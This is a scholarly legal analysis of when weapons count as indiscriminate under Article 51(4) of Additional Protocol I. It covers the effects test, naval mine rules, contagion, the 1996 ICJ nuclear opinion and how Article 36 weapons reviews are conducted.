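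The ICRC has described the test in two ways that can give different results. Its 1987 commentary includes conventional blast, and treats proportionality as helping to determine "where the limits lie". Its later study of customary law refers instead to weapons whose effects are uncontrollable in time and space. If a crew drops a one-tonne bomb on a crowded street, they know roughly how far the blast will reach, so its effects are under control in the ordinary sense. On the 1987 reading, the bomb can still fail limb (c), because nobody can reduce its blast to an acceptable size in that street. On the narrower reading it passes, and only the separate rule on proportionality could prohibit the attack. However, the narrower reading is more likely to prohibit a weapon that is out of control in a place where few people are likely to encounter it.

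The 1987 reading fits the treaty text better. It matches what many delegates said about the definition in 1975, and "limited as required" would be an odd way to say "controllable". But the customary reading matters for states outside the Protocol, and it describes the weapons that worried the ICRC in 1956.

### Spread in space and persistence in time

The wind or the slope of the ground determines where fire, floodwater and poison gas spread. The British military manual gives the example of an attack on a fuel depot where burning fuel may run downhill into a residential area. The commander can foresee this from a map and must take it into account before attacking. Harm of this kind usually has an upper limit, because the depot holds a known amount of fuel and the fire goes out when the fuel is gone.

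Other weapons stay dangerous long after the attack. In 1942 and 1943 British scientists tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, an island off the Scottish coast. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the tests posed little risk of an epidemic, but the spores survived in the soil and the government kept the island closed until 1990. Unexploded munitions cause a similar problem. Each of the Orkan rockets that hit Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and if 5% fail to explode, about 14 remain live. In 2005 Norway told other states that a commander weighing an attack must count later harm from duds as well as immediate harm. Sweden added that a cluster bomb that scatters bomblets over a large area might be indiscriminate in a populated area.

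The harm from a weapon that persists is harder for an attacker to estimate. A pilot dropping bomblets may know that a street is empty tonight, but cannot know who will walk down it in three years, when the army may have gone home and the military advantage is long past.

### Mines that must disarm themselves

Naval lawyers met this problem before air forces existed, and they dealt with it by regulating how the weapon was built. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both sides laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Some drifted into open water and sank merchant ships after the war had ended. The states at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 thought it impossible to ban such mines, as they admitted in the preamble to Hague Convention VIII. Instead, Article I of the treaty, in the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, sets three conditions:

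- an unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it;
- an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its moorings;
- a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its mark.

The one-hour rule limits how long a drifting mine stays dangerous, and so roughly limits how far it can drift while dangerous. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts about 3.7 km in an hour. Without the rule, it could drift nearly 90 km in a day and still be dangerous. The person laying the mine still cannot steer it, but can work out in advance where it will be dangerous and keep that area away from a busy channel.

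This rule differs in kind from limb (c). A naval inspector can check compliance in a workshop, without estimating how many civilians might die or the military value of sinking a cruiser. It is also based on the assumption that users will lose control, and it requires the danger to end when they do. The safety device in the ICRC's 1956 draft had the same purpose. However, a fixed limit fits only one technology. An hour suits a floating mine but would make no sense for an anchored one meant to guard a harbour for months.

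The treaty sets less strict duties for anchored mines. States must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. When they stop watching the mines, they must warn shipowners of the danger zones, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines. Under Article VI, states that did not yet own mines of the approved pattern promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible, with no fixed deadline.

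Article VII was a more serious weakness because it made the convention apply only if every belligerent was a party, so a single outsider joining a war could release all the others from their obligations. The journal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since it was written. The convention also covers only automatic contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetism, noise or pressure. The article still concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines, although there has been little state practice since 1945.

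Merchant ships still depend on these rules. In June 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated that about 80 mines lay in the usual shipping lanes of the Strait of Hormuz (gCaptain, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*, 2026). Two months later, President Trump announced that none remained in the strait's international waters (MarineLink, *Trump*, 2026). The Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, in *Naval warfare* (2026), relies on the general principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions to protect merchant ships from both direct attack and incidental harm. Those principles apply to every kind of mine, but they do not specify how long a mine may stay live.

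### Contagion

A mine can sink one ship, but every victim of a contagious disease can infect others, so the amount an attacker releases doesn't limit the harm that follows. The ICRC explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that toxins, the poisons some organisms produce, differ from living agents in this respect because they cannot reproduce. An army that releases a kilogram of toxin may misjudge where it drifts, but the amount will not increase.

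Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose *R* stays constant. One first case leads on average to *R* cases in the next generation, *R*² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total after *n* generations, counting the first case, is:

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1)

If *R* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the total approaches 1/(1 − *R*). For *R* = 0.8, that is 1/0.2, or 5. If *R* is above 1, each generation is larger than the last and the formula puts no upper limit on the total.

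| R | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 9.9 | 32 | 225 | 8,814 | no limit while *R* stays at 1.2 |

A small difference in how easily a germ spreads can determine whether anyone can weigh the harm of an attack against the military gain. Suppose the army that releases a germ over an enemy barracks infects 100 soldiers. If each case infects 0.8 other people on average, the army should expect about 500 cases in total, 400 of them among people it never aimed at. That may be a terrible thing to do, but a lawyer could weigh it against the military gain. If each case infects 1.2 others, the army should expect more than 22,000 cases after 20 generations, and the expected total keeps growing, so the lawyer has no final figure to weigh.

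These totals are averages, and an outbreak that begins with one person often dies out. If the number of people each case infects varies at random around an average of 1.2 (a Poisson distribution), about 69% of outbreaks from a single case end by themselves. With ten independent first cases, the chance that the outbreak dies out falls to about 2%, and with 100 it is practically zero, so an attacker who infects a whole barracks can't count on the disease dying out by chance.

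Real epidemics also stop growing eventually, either because they run short of people to infect or because doctors bring *R* below 1 through vaccination and quarantine. The first limit may take effect only after many people have been infected. In the simplest model, a city where everyone mixes freely and nobody starts out immune, a disease with an *R* of 1.2 infects about 31% of the inhabitants before it dies out. The second limit depends on what the victims do. Limb (c) does not specify who must be able to limit the effects, but if the other side's doctors counted, plague would be more lawful against a country with good hospitals than against a poor one. It makes more sense to ask what the attacker can do to limit the effects, and the attacker can do almost nothing after the release.

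The attacker also has to estimate *R* beforehand, and it depends on crowding, immunity and behaviour as well as on the germ, and war changes all three. Mauri (2022), in *The Use of CBRN Weapons in Armed Conflict*, lists four properties that the ICRC finds in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents alike: toxicity, latency, persistency and transmissibility. Latency makes contagion worse, because an infected soldier who feels well for a week can travel a long way. Several generations of infection may pass before anyone notices the outbreak.

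Most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so their lawyers can condemn these weapons without the effects test. Contagion is still the best guide to what limb (c) means, because a contagious weapon fails the test on every reading. Anything else that copies itself, including a computer worm, multiplies in the same way.

### Harm through water, power and health systems

Some effects spread through the services that people depend on. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft disabled much of Iraq's electricity supply. Without power, pumps could not deliver clean water and treatment plants could not process sewage, and disease followed. Lawyers call these "reverberating" or knock-on effects. A bomb that hits a generator precisely and kills nobody at the power station can still cause illness weeks later in a suburb that no aircraft has attacked.

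*Proportionality and precautions in attack* finds growing agreement that attackers must consider reasonably foreseeable knock-on effects, but says the precise scope of this duty is unclear. It cites a 2014 United States statement that parties planning a cyber attack should consider the risk of "cascading effects" on civilians. It also cites an expert group's manual on air and missile warfare, whose commentary described the issue as not entirely settled but still accepted reasonable foreseeability as the standard and excluded effects that are too remote.

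Foreseeability is a workable test of which effects count in easy cases. If a city's only pumping station runs on mains electricity, anyone who cuts the power can expect the taps to run dry. It is harder to predict how many people will then fall ill, because that depends on the weather, how long repairs take and whether aid agencies can bring in water. An attacker could always claim that such later effects were too uncertain to count. But planners choose power stations as targets because they expect the loss of power to disrupt other things, so it would be strange to let them count that disruption as an advantage and ignore it when it affects a hospital.

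It is less clear that knock-on harm belongs under limb (c). *Proportionality and precautions in attack* notes that such harm is also relevant to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but deals only with proportionality and precautions. Knock-on harm depends mostly on the target rather than the weapon. A guided bomb, a commando with explosives and a piece of malicious code could all cause the same blackout, and it would be odd to call all three indiscriminate by nature. The *method*, which limb (c) also covers, is a better candidate for the ban. A campaign to shut down a country's whole electricity grid might be a method whose effects nobody can limit, even if every weapon used in it is precise.

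### Does the effects test add anything to proportionality?

If all of limb (c)'s limits come from elsewhere in the Protocol, it might prohibit nothing that the other articles allow. Sari does not draw that conclusion, but his reading could lead to it, since he holds that for an ordinary attack on a building, limb (c) simply refers back to proportionality.

The critic is largely right about bombs, shells and fires, whose harm a commander can estimate. The effects test matters more where there is no particular attack to assess, or where the harm cannot be reliably estimated.

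A state that reviews a new weapon under Article 36 does not yet know which targets its forces will attack, so it has no specific military advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians. It can still check whether the weapon has any means of limiting its effects, such as a timer, a fixed quantity of poison or a way to switch it off, and limb (c) gives it a reason to do so.

Estimates are a harder problem. Suppose the army's scientists think the germ's *R* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. A commander who plans on the lower figure expects about 500 cases from the 100 infected soldiers. Averaging over both possibilities gives about 11,500 cases after 20 generations, nearly all of them from the higher figure, and the average keeps rising. A commander who assessed proportionality carefully would include that risk and reject the attack, but it is easy to leave the risk out by being optimistic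 about a number nobody has measured. The effects test leaves much less room for optimism because the commander has to say what will stop the spread.

The proportionality rule may not cover a commander who honestly expects no civilian harm. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and it killed many civilians. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010. Sari cites their reasoning that the rule did not apply because Klein had not expected any civilian casualties. Nobody argued that his bombs were uncontrollable, so limb (c) would not have changed the outcome. But by the same reasoning, a commander who uses a contagious weapon and sincerely believes that the germ will stay inside the barracks does not breach proportionality either. Limb (c) might still apply to him, because the words "cannot be limited" seem to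 describe the weapon, whatever its user believes.

Sari would probably resist this last step. He reads all of Article 51(4) as concerned with intentions and expectations, so the commander's honest mistake would count under limb (c) too. The wording here counts against this reading, at least for a weapon that no user could limit in any setting. Under limb (b), he is willing to infer a lack of proper intention from the weapon itself, whatever the attacker claims, and there is no obvious reason to treat limb (c) more leniently.

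### When civilian harm is larger than the military effect

Luigi Daniele, another legal scholar, proposed in 2024 to narrow what proportionality can excuse. The rule covers "incidental" civilian harm, and Daniele argues that harm is incidental only if it is a side effect of the attack. If an attacker is almost certain to directly harm more civilians than military targets, he considers the civilian harm the main result and the attack indiscriminate from the start, whatever its military advantage. Sari, who wrote his article to refute this view, calls it the Lesser Effects Thesis.

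Daniele's example is a tower block full of civilians with an enemy unit in the basement. On his view, an attacker who brings down the block has in effect made the residents part of the target. This view is appealing because comparing two numbers leaves less room for argument than the vague word "excessive", which an army can use to justify a great many deaths if it values its targets highly enough.

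Sari replies that only limb (c) could apply. The attacker aims at the unit in the basement, which rules out limb (a), and the bomb is accurate enough to hit the building, which rules out limb (b). The relevant limit under limb (c) is proportionality, the rule that Daniele wants to set aside.

He also objects to Daniele's account of the word "incidental". Another Hague treaty of 1907, Convention IX on naval bombardment, allowed warships to shell military works in an undefended port and relieved the commander of responsibility for "unavoidable" damage to the town. The French original uses *involontaires*, or involuntary. Naval gunners found their range by firing trial shots and adjusting their aim, so some shells were bound to hit only houses. The treaty treated that damage as incidental because the gunners did not want it, however large it was compared with the damage to the docks.

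Sari has the stronger argument under current law. The Protocol compares civilian harm with military advantage, which a head count does not measure. Attacking one enemy commander in a car with two civilians could bring a greater military advantage than attacking a hundred soldiers in a barracks, yet Daniele's rule could make the attack on the car unlawful without any weighing of harm against advantage. Daniele's concern is still fair, and existing law partly addresses it. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga over an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro, where fighters had attacked both a military camp and the villagers. The judges held that the means used and the number of victims can help show that attackers were deliberately targeting civilians, which proportionality does not excuse.

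The disagreement would matter for a germ with an *R* of 0.8. If the 400 people who catch the disease from the 100 soldiers are all civilians, they outnumber the soldiers four to one. Daniele could call the attack indiscriminate on those figures alone, provided the spread was nearly certain and infections passed from person to person counted as direct harm. Sari would first have to ask what the army gained by making 100 soldiers ill.

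## Banned in itself or only in some uses

A pilot could follow a rule that allowed incendiary bombs against an isolated base but not against a town, but that rule wouldn't settle whether a government may own such bombs at all. To decide whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, lawyers must first choose which of its possible uses count.

### Three tests

They could choose in three ways:

- Under an *any-use test*, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it has no lawful use at all. A single lawful use, anywhere, saves it.
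- Under a *normal-use test*, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its owner cannot use it lawfully in its normal or expected role.
- Under an *every-use test*, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its owner cannot use it lawfully in even one of the settings where it expects to use it.

An unguided missile with a conventional warhead and a CEP of 1 km is, like the Scud, too inaccurate to fire lawfully at a ministry in a city. The same missile could be fairly effective against an armoured division camped across 4 km of empty desert. The hit formula puts about 94% of shots inside the camp, and the rest would land on sand.

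The open sea is a harder case. If a lone warship is treated as a target with a 100-metre radius, about one missile in 145 will hit it. The missile fails the aiming test even more badly than in the city, but with no civilian ships nearby the misses harm nobody. Whether the attack is unlawful depends on whether the word "consequently" in Article 51(4) adds a separate requirement, which is disputed. The table assumes that it does, so firing the missile at the ship is wasteful but lawful.

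| Where the owner expects to use the missile | Any-use test | Normal-use test | Every-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserts and open sea only | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Mostly deserts and open sea, sometimes cities | Lawful | Lawful | Indiscriminate by nature |
| Mostly cities | Lawful | Indiscriminate by nature | Indiscriminate by nature |

The missile passes the any-use test whatever its owner plans to do with it. It fails the every-use test if the owner plans to use it against even one city, and many other weapons would fail for the same reason. For example, most air forces own large guided bombs that they expect to drop on remote bunkers and occasionally on targets in towns, where the blast may be excessive.

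### Who applies which test

The United States applies the any-use test in its Law of War Manual. Britain took a similar position when it voted for Article 51 in 1977. Its 2004 military manual is less consistent. It names the V-1 and the Scud as weapons that the rule probably covers, although a crew could have aimed an early Scud at a large, isolated airbase. These examples seem to be based on how armies actually used the weapons.

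The ICRC's position is closer to the normal-use test. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". According to Townley, the ICRC's commentary limits this to the weapon's foreseeable uses. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to imagine every possible misuse, and it would be odd if the manufacturer could rely on a lawful use that nobody foresees. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer who writes on weapons law, also starts from a weapon's normal, intended use.

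Michael Schmitt, an American scholar, leans towards the any-use test. He has argued that an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful where there are no civilians. But he thinks the law on accuracy can change. In an article that Townley quotes, Schmitt and Christopher Markham note that bombs from a B-17 in the Second World War had a CEP of more than 3,000 feet (over 900 metres), which would count as indiscriminate today. They think it plausible that lawyers will one day regard unguided air-dropped bombs "as such" as unlawful. A strict any-use test could never produce that result, because however accurate other bombs become, an unguided bomb could still be used lawfully against a target in an empty desert.

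United Nations investigators have come closest to the every-use test, at least in their wording. A commission on Syria judged barrel bombs, the improvised explosives that government helicopters dropped on towns, to be inherently indiscriminate. A panel of experts on Yemen called the Houthis' missiles and free-flight rockets "indiscriminate by nature" because nobody could predict accurately where they would land. These statements go too far if read literally, since a crew could drop a barrel bomb on a remote outpost. Townley thinks the Syria commission meant that dropping barrel bombs from helicopters over populated areas is unlawful. That is probably right, because the commission was investigating attacks on towns and did not need to decide whether the bombs could be used lawfully elsewhere.

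### The nuclear weapons opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". One lawful use would be enough for a yes, so the question came close to being a test of whether any use could be lawful. The Court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that does not bind states but carries a good deal of weight.

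The judges found, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaties nor customary law contain a comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such. They also said that the principles of IHL apply to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. Under those principles, states must never attack civilians and must therefore never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". The Court presumably meant weapons that prevent their users from distinguishing, since the phrase taken literally would cover every artillery shell, none of which can tell targets apart. Later in the opinion, it referred to means of warfare that "would preclude any distinction" between the two kinds of target.

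The nuclear states accepted that IHL applied to their weapons but argued that a nuclear attack could comply with it. Britain gave as examples a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or against troops in a sparsely populated area, where civilian casualties might be comparatively few. The United States argued similarly, and LCNP's *The Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice and the Statute* records that Russia also thought legality would depend on the circumstances.

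Other states replied that nobody could confine the blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear explosion to lawful targets, in time or in space, so every use would be unlawful. The Court came close to accepting their premise when it observed that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time" (quoted in Sinha, 2022). This wording resembles the ICRC's 1956 draft and its later account of the weapons that limb (c) covers. If the Court had taken its own observation at face value, it could have held that all nuclear weapons fail the effects test.

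The Court found both sides' arguments incomplete. No state defending limited use of nuclear weapons had specified the precise circumstances that would justify it, or had shown that it would not escalate into an all-out nuclear exchange. The Court considered the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with international humanitarian law, but did not have enough to conclude with certainty that every use would break the law.

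A nuclear depth charge might kill only the crew of a submarine, but if the enemy's likely reply counts as one of its effects, those effects may have no limit. Lawyers don't usually count the reply, because it is a separate decision and any attack can provoke one. Still, a nuclear reply is easier to foresee than many of the knock-on effects that attackers already have to consider, and it would do far more harm.

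### A vote of seven to seven

In its main conclusion, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when the survival of a state is at stake. The fourteen judges divided equally, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt the text. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, he wrote that this was exceptional enough for him to abandon his usual reluctance to write separately.

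The judges who voted against the text did so for opposite reasons. One group thought it too weak. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* considers the use or threat of nuclear weapons illegal in any circumstances. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* argues that the Court had enough law and evidence to answer one way or the other, and objects to a result that might leave states to decide for themselves when a nuclear attack was lawful.

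In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, the American judge Schwebel (1996) disagreed, arguing that fifty years of state practice supported the legality of using nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. His example, which Townley cites, was a nuclear attack on a submarine that had fired its own nuclear missiles or was about to.

The campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2023) argues that the judges really split ten to four on general illegality, because three of the dissenters wanted a stronger ban. That is a fair reading of their opinions, but the Court voted on both sentences together, and the revised count doesn't settle what the majority meant by "generally".

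The British judge, Higgins (1996), pressed this point hardest in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, complaining that the Court had listed the principles of IHL and then announced a conclusion without applying them. The Court's word "generally" might refer to the number of nuclear uses that would be unlawful, to particular types of nuclear weapon, or to rules that states could satisfy only in exceptional cases. If the Court meant that the uses states realistically expect would be unlawful, it was applying something like the normal-use test, and the submarine was an exception that did not change the general finding. The Court never said whether it meant this.

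Higgins also tried to define an indiscriminate weapon, and noted that experts had not settled on a definition. A 1973 report published by the ICRC dealt with weapons that strike soldiers and civilians alike because of the way forces commonly use them. At a conference in Lucerne the next year, experts asked instead whether forces could use a weapon with enough accuracy against the chosen target, given its effects in time and space. She concluded that, on either view, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is "incapable of being targeted at a military objective only".

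Under Higgins's definition, a weapon is not indiscriminate merely because it harms nearby civilians, so an accurate nuclear missile might not count as indiscriminate. The limits on using such a weapon then come mainly from proportionality, which Higgins applied strictly. She held that massive civilian casualties could be justified only if the military advantage concerned the survival of a state or the prevention of vast suffering among its own people, and only if there was no other way to destroy the target.

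She applied the any-use test to a whole class of weapons. Under that test, IHL could make the class unlawful only if no use of any type of weapon in it, anywhere, could ever comply. She accepted that states might have "very limited prospects" of complying with IHL when using nuclear weapons, but thought this was different from finding their use generally unlawful.

The answer therefore depends on how broadly lawyers define the class of weapon. The radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a one-megaton bomb has about ten times the blast radius of a one-kiloton bomb and devastates about a hundred times the area. If both count as the same weapon, the large bomb is not banned in itself as long as the small one has a lawful use at sea. If lawyers assess each design separately, the megaton bomb needs a lawful use of its own. Higgins allowed for the narrower approach,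 because she thought it would be unlawful to use any *specific* nuclear weapon that could not make the required distinction.

The Court's sentence on survival is just as open to dispute. Townley takes it as rough guidance to states that only when their survival is at stake could the military need be great enough for a nuclear attack to comply with IHL. Higgins feared it meant that a use which broke IHL might still be lawful if the state was desperate enough. Her reading goes further than any nuclear state had claimed, and it is hard to reconcile with the judges' unanimous view, elsewhere in the opinion, that any use of nuclear weapons should be compatible with IHL.

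### The nuclear declarations

The Court avoided deciding whether Article 51(4) itself applies to nuclear weapons. It noted that the 1974–77 conference had held no substantive debate on them, and relied on customary law. When the United States signed the Protocol in 1977, it declared that it understood the new rules not to regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. Britain made a similar declaration when it ratified in 1998, as did France when it joined in 2001. Belgium, Germany and other NATO members stated that the Protocol, or the rules it introduced on the use of weapons, concerned only conventional weapons. Ireland instead declared in 1999 that nuclear weapons remain subject to existing international law, as the Court had confirmed, even if the Protocol does not directly govern them.

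The British declaration refers to rules that the Protocol *introduced*, which leaves older customary rules in force. The International Court of Justice similarly recalled that all states are bound by the parts of the Protocol that merely expressed existing custom in 1977. This weakens the case for applying limb (c), the effects test, to nuclear weapons. If the test was new in 1977, as Sweden's remark about "new elements" suggests, these declarations exclude it as treaty law for nuclear weapons, and it can apply to them only if it was already custom or has become custom since. The ban on weapons that nobody can aim at a military target has older support, but modern nuclear missiles can be aimed quite accurately.

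The declarations are weak evidence that the states that made them thought nuclear weapons would fail Article 51(4). The Protocol also introduced rules on environmental damage and on reprisals against civilians, and either could worry a nuclear planner even if the argument about warships and deserts is correct.

### Results, knowledge and expectations

Townley traces many of these disagreements to two older legal debates, one of which is about rules and standards. A rule requires a fixed response when certain easily identified facts are present, as with the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons. A standard, such as proportionality, states a general aim and leaves people to judge how it applies. The ban on indiscriminate attacks combines the two, because it prohibits certain weapons outright but relies largely on proportionality to decide which effects are acceptable.

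The other debate is over objective and subjective tests. A subjective test depends on what the attacker intended or knew. An objective test depends on an outside measure, such as what a reasonable person would have expected. Lawyers can also be tempted to judge an attack by its results, which differs from both tests.

Suppose an officer fires the unguided missile at an army headquarters in a city. The manufacturer has told him that its CEP is 50 metres, but it is really 1 km. By luck, the missile hits the headquarters and kills no civilians. Judged by its result, the attack is unobjectionable. The officer is also blameless on a subjective test, because he aimed at a lawful target with a weapon he believed to be accurate. But the attack is unlawful on an objective test of what the missile could be expected to do, because the missile is too inaccurate to be aimed at that target. If it had hit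 a school instead, only the judgment based on results would change.

The text of Article 51(4) gives some support to the objective test. Limbs (b) and (c) depend on what a weapon "cannot" do, and the closing condition concerns attacks "of a nature" to strike without distinction. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, whom Townley quotes, thinks "nature" in the Protocol's separate ban on weapons causing unnecessary suffering refers to the weapon's objective character, and the same reasoning fits here. But the article prohibits *attacks*, and it is hard to describe an attack without asking what the attacker was aiming at.

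Outside investigators can usually see the craters and the bodies but not the targeting files, so they are under constant pressure to judge attacks by their results. Richard Goldstone led the 2009 United Nations mission on Gaza, which concluded that Israel had deliberately targeted civilians. Two years later he wrote that his report would have been a different document if he had known what Israel disclosed afterwards. The ICTY also had to draw inferences from results when it tried General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. Its judges noted that successive shells had not landed any closer to a nearby military building, and took this as a sign that the gunners were not correcting their fire towards it. Using results as evidence of aim in this way is more defensible than treating a high death toll as proof of an indiscriminate attack.

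Townley wants states to agree in advance on kinds of attack that they will treat as indiscriminate, a standard he calls "objective recklessness". An attack would count as indiscriminate if using that type of weapon in that setting carried a high risk of breaching the principle of distinction, whether or not the commander knew of the risk. For example, he suggests that states might rule out dropping certain unguided munitions from above a set height into some populated areas. The agreement would probably be a political commitment rather than a treaty, and he does not propose the standard as a test of criminal guilt.

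Armed forces have already adopted policies of this kind. In 2012 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan decided to stop using air-dropped munitions against civilian homes, and the African Union's mission in Somalia has restricted mortar and artillery fire in populated areas except in extreme need. Critics might object that fixed categories would restrict commanders too much in an emergency, or would encourage the enemy to place its forces where the categories protected them. Townley replies that states could try the scheme for a limited time, and that defenders already hide among civilians.

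His proposal leaves out the details that matter most. He rejects the campaign against wide-area explosive weapons as dangerously imprecise, but his own example leaves others to specify the height, the munition and the kind of area, and states would argue about those details. The proposal is still a better way to deal with a weapon like the barrel bomb than arguing over the weapon's nature, because it condemns the bomb's use where people are dying from it.

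### Does one lawful use save a weapon?

The wording of the ban supports the desert argument, because a missile that a crew can direct at an armoured division in the desert is not one that "cannot be directed" at a military objective. Many delegates understood the text this way in 1975. This reading does not reduce civilians' legal protection, because firing the same missile into a city remains unlawful. Townley makes a similar point about simple landmines, which may have limited effects if an army marks them and uses them as a barrier against an advancing enemy. States that want to give up a weapon's lawful uses as well can do so by treaty, as many have with landmines and cluster munitions.

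But this argument would exempt almost every weapon. Suppose an army drops anthrax on an enemy garrison that is alone on an island like Gruinard, with no civilians to infect. If that imaginary attack is enough for anthrax to pass the effects test, anthrax is no longer a standard example of a weapon banned under limb (c), and only the treaties on biological weapons prohibit it. Even Japan's balloon bombs might pass if their makers could identify a stretch of ocean containing only enemy warships. Limbs (b) and (c) would then prohibit hardly any weapon that the ban on careless attacks did not already cover.

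Armies also buy weapons for the wars they expect to fight. Higgins accepted the any-use test but doubted that weapons suited only for use against submarines or in deserts could give a nuclear state all it needs for effective deterrence. The International Court of Justice added that if an envisaged use of a weapon would violate IHL, threatening that use is also unlawful. A state therefore cannot justify a threat to destroy cities by showing that it could lawfully use a nuclear weapon against a submarine.

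Under existing law, the desert argument probably defeats a total ban based on Article 51(4) alone, provided the lawful use is realistic, but it doesn't entitle the weapon's owner to general approval. Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon for one setting and restrict it in another. The United States Air Force did roughly this in 1992, when its lawyers found a new anti-armour munition lawful as such but advised using it among concentrations of civilians only if the military need was great and the expected civilian casualties were not excessive. A state that defends a missile by citing its use in the desert should likewise be able to show that its orders, training and target lists limit the missile to that setting.

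## How states apply and enforce the rule

Government lawyers usually decide in private whether a weapon is indiscriminate, long before any court hears of it. During the drafting of the Protocol, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) records that the idea won little support. Article 36 instead requires each state to review its own weapons. Jevglevskaja (2017), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, identifies Germany and Britain as the article's main proponents. Since 1961, Germany had required its forces to develop weapons within existing law.

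### How a weapons review works

The duty to review arises when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or a new way of fighting. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) sets out when the reviews should take place. A state that makes a weapon should review it at the design stage, again while engineers build and test prototypes, and in any case before signing a production contract. A state that buys a weapon should finish its review before the purchase, and it cannot simply rely on the seller's legal opinion or another government's.

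"New" means new to the state, so an army that buys a forty-year-old rocket for the first time has to review it. A state may also have to review a weapon after modifying it, joining another treaty or getting new evidence about what the weapon does. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, would require a review of a modified weapon only if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but converting software that defends a state's own networks into software that attacks an enemy's would. Some governments and scholars want continuous review instead, especially for systems that keep learning after approval.

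Damian Copeland, an Australian army lawyer, describes four usual steps in a weapons review in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The reviewer first checks whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and then whether a particular treaty prohibits or restricts it. If none does, the reviewer applies the general bans, including the one on indiscriminate weapons. Finally, the state may add its own limits as a matter of policy. Reviewers normally leave the rules on individual attacks, such as proportionality, to the commanders who will use the weapon.

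Reviewers apply the aiming and effects tests at the third step, and both tests depend on technical evidence. According to the ICRC, the reviewer should examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the failure rate and the area the weapon covers. The reviewer should also ask whether the foreseeable effects can be limited to the target or controlled in time and space, and how dangerous the weapon remains to civilians once it has served its military purpose. This wording is close to that of the ICRC's 1956 draft, so a reviewer who follows the guide looks for loss of control as well as excessive harm.

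Reviewers have to judge this evidence against some assumed use of the weapon. Belgium's reviewers, like the ICRC, look at its normal use. New Zealand considers "all likely operational environments". The United States applies its any-use test to the new weapon and then reviews specific operations separately, according to a statement quoted in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

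Germany has a more demanding condition. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that the German defence ministry introduces a weapon only if there is a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" for using it lawfully. A missile that the army could lawfully fire only at ships in an empty ocean would probably fail. This is a condition for buying weapons, so failing it wouldn't show that Germany considers the missile unlawful in itself. But a weapon can't meet the condition through the kind of far-fetched lawful use that would satisfy the any-use test.

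### The Dutch procedure

The Netherlands has had a review commission since 1978, and Boulanin and Verbruggen describe how it works. A branch of the armed forces that wants a new weapon sends a request to the commission's secretary. A working group of lawyers, doctors, policy staff and officers from each service investigates and drafts an opinion. The commission, chaired by the Chief of Defence, must agree on the opinion by consensus before it goes to the defence minister, whose decision binds all the forces.

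The working group accepts a manufacturer's technical data if experience gives it reason to trust them, but it never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that the weapon is legal. It may give some weight to another government's assessment if that government explains its reasoning. It can also ask the armed forces, the manufacturer or a scientific institute for more tests.

The commission can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. It has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Any conditions become part of the operating instructions or the Chief of Defence's directives. The commission also warns the requesting service early if it is likely to reject a weapon, so that the service can withdraw the request or propose something else. The number of formal rejections therefore understates how many weapons the process has stopped.

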